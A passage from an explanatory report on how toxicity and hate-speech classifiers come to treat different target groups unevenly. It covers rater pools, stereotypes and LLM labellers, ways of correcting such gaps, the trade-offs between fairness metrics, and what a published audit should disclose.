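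A second study was closer to ordinary dataset labelling, with 173 raters and 571 posts. Six people rated each post. The associations were in the same direction but weaker. Neither study included matching posts about another group, so they show which raters are more lenient about abuse of Black people but not whether those raters are stricter about abuse of other groups.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the raters' judgements of the posts prejudiced against Black people. The scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). This suggests that Perspective had learned one group's view of such posts, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and the researchers call this analysis a pilot. Even a clear difference wouldn't show who had labelled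 Perspective's training data.

Raters' own group membership has a smaller average effect. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), three pools of young American raters, one African American, one LGBTQ and one neither, labelled the same 25,500 news comments. Each pool gave every comment five ratings, for 382,500 in total.

The third pool's odds of calling a comment an identity attack were 0.905 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.942 times the African American pool's. If the LGBTQ pool saw identity attacks in 20% of comments, the third pool would see them in about 18.5%. But the third pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to see insults.

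The pools differed little on average but sharply on particular comments. On about 12% of comments, one of the specialised pools and the third pool differed by at least a full point on a four-point toxicity scale. In one comment, the writer expressed fear for gay members of their own family. Four of the five raters in the third pool called it toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. The researchers picked this example from the comments with the largest disagreements, so chance may have exaggerated the split. Even so, a majority vote in the third pool would have taught a model that a supportive comment was toxic.

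Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each pool's labels. Compared with the third pool's model, the LGBTQ pool's model more often scored harmless comments containing "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim" below toxic comments about other subjects. The African American pool's model was better for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer", so choosing raters from one affected group did not make the model fairer to every group. The pools labeled the same comments, so the differences between models probably came from the labels, although randomness in training could account for some of them.

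### Stereotypes about the target

Raters also bring general opinions of the people a comment is about. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023), 857 American adults judged 56 posts about eight groups, including liberals, communists, women, Muslims and immigrants. They also rated how friendly, helpful, peaceful and intelligent a typical member of each group was.

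Raters gave 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point of the group's perceived intelligence on an eight-point scale, or about 23% more across the whole scale. Ratings of warmth made no clear difference. The effect is modest and may be smaller for clearer cases, since earlier raters had disagreed about these posts.

The paper's preprint, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), examined 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained research assistants. It estimated stereotypes from how closely a group's name is associated with words for warmth and competence in Wikipedia text. Posts about groups associated with competence were less likely to be labelled hateful, the reverse of the result for untrained raters. The researchers suggest that trained raters don't see dominant groups as typical targets of hate. The study didn't compare matched posts, so the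 posts about those groups may simply have been less hateful.

When the team trained a classifier on these labels 100 times, it made more wrongful flags and more misses on posts about groups that Wikipedia text associates with coldness and incompetence. The trained raters had also disagreed most about those posts. But the classifier was weak, with an average F1 score of 0.48, and the posts about some groups may have been harder to judge.

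### When a language model does the labelling

Developers increasingly use language models to label or generate training data. This removes the differences between individual raters but not the model's own leaning. If a model flags an insult to socialists 80% of the time and one to libertarians 40% of the time, taking the majority verdict of five independent runs widens the gap from 40 points to 62. The same would happen with five people who shared that leaning. Adding different models may help less than expected, because they often agree on disputed cases, as Wang and Song's four models did on HateCheck.

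Nikolaev and Mattheis ran a small test of language models' labels. Google's Gemma 4 flagged documents in the Dolma sample as extremist, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini checked them. An expert then read 30 documents that both models had called extremist, and classed ten as extremist and six as hate speech without extremist content. Four were news articles about extremism or terrorism, and most of the rest were heated or hard to place. One expert and 30 documents can't give a reliable error rate, but the news articles show that two models can agree on a label because of a text's subject.

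OpenAI's early experience is also a reason for caution about artificial training data. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many artificial examples as their existing training set held, and labelled them automatically based on the instructions or examples they had given the generating model. Adding them made the moderation model worse, although it had benefited from the smaller, carefully designed set.

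Giving a labelling model a range of personas is evidently a poor substitute for asking a varied pool of human raters. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* cites earlier research in which personas often explained less than 10% of the variation in subjective labels.

### Telling the causes apart

A developer who has the training data, the labels and the model can separate many of these causes. The cheapest check is to give the matched pairs to people from the original rater pool, showing each person only one version of each pair. Suppose a site forbids insulting anyone, and the check produces these invented results:

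| | Nurses | Dentists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' majority labels | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Moderator's flags | 68% | 52% | 16 points |

The raters treat the two professions almost alike, so their judgement probably isn't the main cause of the moderator's 16-point gap. The developer should check how often each profession's name appears in toxic and harmless training examples. If the raters had shown the same gap, the moderator would probably be reproducing their judgement, and it would be worth comparing their labels with the written instructions, because they may have been following a definition that protects nurses.

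Splitting the labels by rater group shows whether the pool's composition matters. If conservative raters flag more insults to one party and liberal raters flag more insults to the other, a different mix of raters would have produced a different gap. Training a separate model on each group's labels, as Goyal and colleagues did, shows how much of this disagreement carries over to the moderator. Training each model several times helps distinguish the raters' effect from ordinary variation between runs.

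Retraining a model on rebalanced data tests whether word frequencies contribute to the gap, provided there is also a control with the same amount of randomly chosen extra data. Without that control, Dixon and colleagues couldn't have ruled out that any additional text would have helped. Even with the control, rebalancing can reduce a gap that raters caused, so the test works best after someone has checked a sample of the labels.

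A tester can change a language model's policy prompt without changing the model. In the Dolma study, Gemma 4 flagged 301 documents under one definition of extremism and 195 under another. If a gap between two targets disappears when the definition changes, the definition was at least part of the cause. Training is the more likely cause if the gap stays. In Wang and Song's test, adding a definition barely reduced Hy4 Preview's excess misses for hate against women, so the missing definition explains little of that gap.

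The contributions of different causes don't have to add up to the whole gap, because the causes can affect each other. Raters may be stricter about comments aimed at a group partly because they see so much abuse of it, and a model may ignore an instruction because its training data contradicts it. An experiment that changes one cause measures the effect of that change with the others held fixed.

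### What outsiders can't establish about closed models

An outsider testing a commercial service can change the comment and sometimes the instructions, but not the training. That is enough to find the words that trigger a flag. Markov and colleagues removed pieces of text one at a time as long as the model's score stayed at 0.8 or above, which cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. Anyone with access to a service's scores can do the same. If a harmless comment is reduced to "Catholics", the name is clearly driving the score, but the test doesn't show how the model learned to react to it.

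Rozado found that OpenAI's 2023 filter scored insults to women higher than insults to men, which could have several causes. The training data may have contained more abuse of women, or raters may have judged such abuse more severely. The labelling instructions may also have included women but not men among the "chosen groups", although OpenAI's public definition covers both. Pretraining could also have contributed. Each of these could produce the same scores, so testing more template sentences wouldn't identify which were responsible.

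Companies could settle much of this by publishing their labelling instructions, the make-up of their rater pools, and counts of toxic and harmless examples for each target. Downloadable models allow more experiments, because anyone can train them further, but their makers often keep the original data private. With open collections such as Dolma, researchers can search the text and, with enough computing power, train a model with part of it removed.

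## Correcting a gap and checking the correction

A site that rents a closed moderator can reword the policy prompt, hide names before it sends a comment, add other models or move the threshold. It can't change the training examples or the raters, so if those caused the gap, the site can only use these changes to offset it.

### Rewording the policy prompt

A clearer prompt can close a gap caused by vague wording, and trying one takes almost no effort. It only helps if the moderator responds to prompts, and Chance and Chang couldn't steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard this way.

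Adding a definition is often not enough. Hy4 Preview, for example, still missed some hate against women after being given one. The models' explanations suggest what else to add. Hy4 didn't flag "I really can't stand women like you" because, it explained, the sentence expressed dislike of one individual, but it classed the same sentence about trans people as hostility to a group. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women. A site could add that an attack on "women like you" counts as an attack on women. Whether this would help is a guess until someone tests it, because a model's explanation may not describe what caused its verdict.

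A general instruction to be fair can help a little. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, gave such an instruction to Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. Swapping the race in a comment then changed the model's score by an average of 2.0 points on a 100-point scale, down from 2.6. The model's accuracy on comments about religion rose from 77.5% to 80.5%, but the gap in missed abuse between women and men grew from 3.7 to 5.2 points.

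Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, went further and told the model what result to produce. They show it several versions of a sentence that differ only in the group mentioned, and ask for scores no more than 0.02 apart. In their example, scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 become 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. At a threshold of 0.8, the moderator would have flagged two of the three versions before the correction and none after.

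On one dataset, the variance between groups fell from about 0.11 to 0.0001 or less. But the prompt also has the model add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in turn, so that they aren't identical. Those offsets alone have a variance of 0.000067, almost exactly the figure in many of the corrected runs. The model had apparently given every version the same base score and added the offsets. All the test sentences were hateful and the researchers didn't measure accuracy, so a model that scored every version around 0.1 would have had equally low variance.

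### Hiding the target's name

If a moderator reacts to a name, the site can replace the name before the moderator sees the comment. This addresses associations the moderator learned in training without retraining it, but the site needs a reliable way to find the target in each comment.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, tested the idea on politicians. They put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person. That makes 42 combinations of model and language, and nearly 25 million judgements. For each sentence, they calculated

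inconsistency = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of names that received each label. The result is zero if every name gets the same label, and highest if the names split evenly between the three. The average over all sentences was above zero in all 42 combinations. Models tended to rate the same sentence more favourably for left-wing and centrist politicians than for far-right ones, and larger models had stronger biases.

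The researchers then had GPT-4 invent a replacement name for each politician, matching gender, birth year and country of origin. Inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly in most combinations. Models still rated women's names slightly better, and Russian and other non-Western names worse. A label such as "Person A" would also remove these clues to gender and origin, though Elbouanani and colleagues didn't test one.

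Rating sentiment isn't the same as enforcing a rule, so the benefit for moderation could be larger or smaller. The researchers also left out sentences that a new name would make false or odd, such as ones that mention the politician's office. A live site can't leave out such comments, and changing the names would remove some context that a moderator needs.

Hiding the target does not work when the rule depends on who the target is. Under a hate rule that covers nationality but not profession, "Norwegians are parasites" and "Dentists are parasites" both become "[TARGET] are parasites". A moderator that gives identical texts the same verdict must get one of them wrong. Over 100 such pairs, the rule requires a gap of 100 percentage points between the two groups, but the moderator produces none.

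A site can get around this by splitting the decision. One model rates how hostile the text is with the target hidden, another identifies the target, and a short program looks up whether the rule protects that target. This still fails for slurs, where the name is the insult, and for claims like the one about secretly controlling newspapers, which is worse when made about Jews than about dentists.

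### Combining several models

Having several models vote on each comment can cancel biases that differ between the models, but not biases they share. Suppose three models each miss 10% of insults to women and 2% of insults to men. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote misses 2.8% of insults to women and 0.1% of insults to men, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2.7. If they all miss the same insults, the gap stays at 8 points.

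Real models are somewhere in between. Wang and Song's four models shared many of their errors on HateCheck, and three of the four missed more hate against women than against other groups.

Agreement between different models isn't necessarily more trustworthy than agreement between copies of the same model. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) tested groups of three models on 171 posts from a Korean dataset. When three copies of GPT-4o agreed, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 72% for a mixed group.

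The main drawback is the computing resources required. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a German system in which nine models vote. Running all nine at once takes 50 to 75 gigabytes of memory if the models are compact, and 240 to 530 gigabytes if some are very large.

### Setting thresholds by target

If a moderator scores comments about one target too high, the site can raise the threshold for that target, or subtract the excess from the score, which has the same effect. This works whatever caused the excess. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, measured the excess for each of HateCheck's seven groups on 333 matched templates. They then subtracted it from the scores for a separate set of sentences that GPT-3.5 had written. For Perspective's identity attack score, the share of hateful sentences caught changed like this:

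| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 55% | 75% |
| Immigrants | 58% | 69% |
| Women | 62% | 78% |
| Trans people | 85% | 82% |
| Gay people | 95% | 86% |
| Muslims | 95% | 94% |
| Black people | 97% | 84% |

The difference between the best- and worst-protected groups shrank from 42 points to 25, and the average rose from 78% to 81%. But Perspective now missed 16% of the hate against Black people instead of 3%. Site operators who find this unacceptable could lower the thresholds for women, immigrants and disabled people and leave the other thresholds unchanged, but this would produce more wrongful flags.

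The method hardly changed Llama Guard 3's results, because most of its scores are close to 0 or 1 and a small shift rarely moves one across the threshold. The method also needs a rule for comments with two targets. A site using it would have to explain to its users why it applies different thresholds to different groups, even if the purpose is to treat them alike.

### Adding matched pairs to the training data

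A developer can copy each training comment, swap the target and keep the label, so that every name appears equally often in abuse. This addresses the imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found in Jigsaw's data, but it requires retraining. The developer also has to leave out asymmetric pairs, where the copied label would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues tried this with a BERT classifier and online comments about Black and white people:

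| | Ordinary training | With matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score after a swap | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Gap in wrongful flags | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Gap in missed abuse | 10.0 points | 18.5 points |
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 76.8% |

The classifier became much less sensitive to the name, but its errors became more uneven. The error rates come from real comments, which differ in more than the name. The classifier's earlier sensitivity to names may have offset some of those other differences, so that reducing it exposed them. For gender and religion, the disparity in missed abuse fell, but so did accuracy. None of the standard methods tested improved every measure.

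They also penalised the classifier during training for relying on the group's name:

total loss = classification loss + α × reliance on the name,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced the disparity in missed abuse for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy.

Training a model to reduce bias does not guarantee that it will be less biased. ToxDect was the most biased of the models that Jin and colleagues tested, even though its developers had trained it specifically to reduce bias. It scored sentences about Black people up to 0.34 higher than the median score for the same sentence across all seven groups.

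### Changing the raters or how they vote

If the raters caused the gap, the developer can recruit different ones. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated the effect of changing the raters, using 16,221 Americans' judgements of 102,463 comments. They drew pools of 20 people, let one randomly chosen member decide on each comment, and measured how much the toxicity perceived by each group fell. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women dropped from 22.5% to 12%.

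A pool that matched the US population still left Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users with the least protection. When the simulation used a majority vote of five, Black users did as well as white users only once about 60% of the pool was Black. For lesbian, gay and bisexual users, the equivalent figure was about 70%.

The simulation is good evidence that the make-up of a pool matters, but it measures which users are spared comments they dislike, not whom those comments attack. A Black user, for example, may object to an insult aimed at dentists. A developer who wants to close a gap between targets would therefore still have to test the retrained moderator on matched pairs.

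Changing how the votes count is cheaper if the developer has kept each rater's individual labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes training on the full distribution of labels instead of the majority label. In the invented pool where 80% of raters were stricter about insults to socialists, the gap would still be 24 points with this method, instead of widening to 40.

Jury learning could remove the gap. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues train a model to predict how each rater would label a new comment. The site then chooses the makeup of the jury, such as equal numbers from each political side. The software draws many juries with that makeup, predicts their members' labels and combines the predictions. In the invented pool, juries with equal numbers from the two camps would treat insults to socialists and libertarians alike.

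Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for a toxicity task, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The share of non-white members on the juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters. The changed classifications aren't necessarily better, and the method requires knowing who each rater is. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) adds that dividing raters only into members and non-members of a group misses disagreements within the group.

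*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, distinguishes labelling instructions meant to enforce one reading of a rule from those meant to record a range of opinion. A single label for each text makes sense only for the first kind. A site with a clear rule should therefore start by retraining raters who apply it unevenly, and use juries for questions the rule leaves to judgement.

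### How a correction can equalise flags and make decisions worse

Recall the moderator that flagged 68% of comments about nurses and 52% of comments about dentists, under a rule against insulting anyone. Each profession had 100 insulting and 100 harmless comments. Three different corrections bring the gap to zero:

| | Nurses: insults caught | Nurses: harmless flagged | Dentists: insults caught | Dentists: harmless flagged | Flag rate for each | Correct decisions |
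|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 92 | 44 | 80 | 24 | 68%, 52% | 76% |
| Flag more harmless comments about dentists | 92 | 44 | 80 | 56 | 68%, 68% | 68% |
| Miss more insults to nurses | 60 | 44 | 80 | 24 | 52%, 52% | 68% |
| Flag fewer harmless comments about nurses | 92 | 12 | 80 | 24 | 52%, 52% | 84% |

Flag rates alone don't distinguish the last correction from the one above it. Even the last one leaves a problem, because the moderator now makes more mistakes of both kinds about dentists.

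### Why equal flag rates and equal error rates conflict

On a live site, people may insult one target more than another. Let *b* be the share of comments about a target that break the rule, *m* the share of those that the moderator misses, and *w* the share of allowed comments that it wrongly flags. Then

flag rate = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*w*.

If *m* and *w* are the same for two targets, the difference in their flag rates is

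(*b*₁ − *b*₂)(1 − *m* − *w*).

This is zero only if abuse of both targets is equally common or if *m* + *w* = 1. In the second case, the moderator flags harmless comments as often as abusive ones, so its decisions are useless. Achara and Chhabra included such a moderator in their audit as a reference point. It assigned labels at random, so it scored as very fair on equal flag rates despite being very inaccurate.

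Suppose that 20% of comments about dentists and 5% of comments about nurses are insults, and that the moderator catches 80% of insults and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then flags 17.6% of comments about dentists and 5.9% of comments about nurses. To raise the rate for nurses to 17.6% while still catching 80% of the insults, it would have to flag about 14% of the harmless comments about them, seven times as many as before.

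Equal error rates can still leave flags less reliable for one group than for another. In this example, 91% of the flags on comments about dentists are correct, but only 68% of those on comments about nurses are, because insults to nurses are rarer. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that a shared threshold can't always fix this. Even if a score of 0.7 means the same probability of abuse for every group, sometimes the only shared threshold that makes flags equally reliable is at the very top of the scale.

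For a rule that treats both targets alike, equal error rates are a better aim than equal flag rates, because they give someone who writes a harmless comment the same chance of having it removed whichever target it mentions. The two aims don't conflict on matched pairs, where each target has the same number of insults. A site can therefore require equal flag rates on a matched test, but shouldn't require equal removal totals on live comments.

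### Rechecking after a correction

| What to test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Fresh sentences that nobody used to choose the correction | It works only on the old sentences |
| Targets that the correction wasn't meant to affect | The gap has moved elsewhere |
| Misses and wrongful flags for every target | New mistakes have closed the gap |
| Overall accuracy, including on ordinary comments | The correction costs more than it gains |
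| The whole set again after each model update | The correction no longer fits the model |

Testers can easily skip the second row. After Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to Hy4's prompt, a tester who rechecked only the sentences about women would have seen a slight improvement and overlooked the sentences about immigrants that Hy4 newly missed.

The old and corrected moderators should judge the same fresh sentences, so that the tester can calculate an interval for the change itself.

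Corrections to scores are especially likely to go out of date. If a site subtracts 0.13 from every score for comments about Muslims and the company then fixes the excess, the site's correction will create a gap in the opposite direction.

### What a published audit should disclose

To repeat an audit, another tester needs:

- the rule in full, with its date, and the gap it requires for each swap
- every test sentence with its expected verdict, and the rejected sentences with the reasons
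- the model version, dates, interface, policy prompt, settings, threshold and number of repeats
- every raw response, including scores, refusals and technical errors
- the code, the comparisons planned in advance, and all the others that the tester ran
- misses and wrongful flags for each target, with intervals
- how many people labelled the texts, who they were, what instructions they had, and their individual labels
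- every correction the tester tried, including those that failed, and the sentences used to choose between them

*Web(er) of Hate* found that 78 datasets, more than half of those it surveyed, give no demographic details about their raters, and only three report raters' political leanings. For the rest, nobody can check whether a gap between two parties came from a politically one-sided pool of raters. Auditors should publish their raters' demographics and political leanings in a form that doesn't identify individuals.

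Developers may later train models on any sentences an auditor publishes, so the auditor can hold some back and share them privately with anyone who wants to repeat the test.
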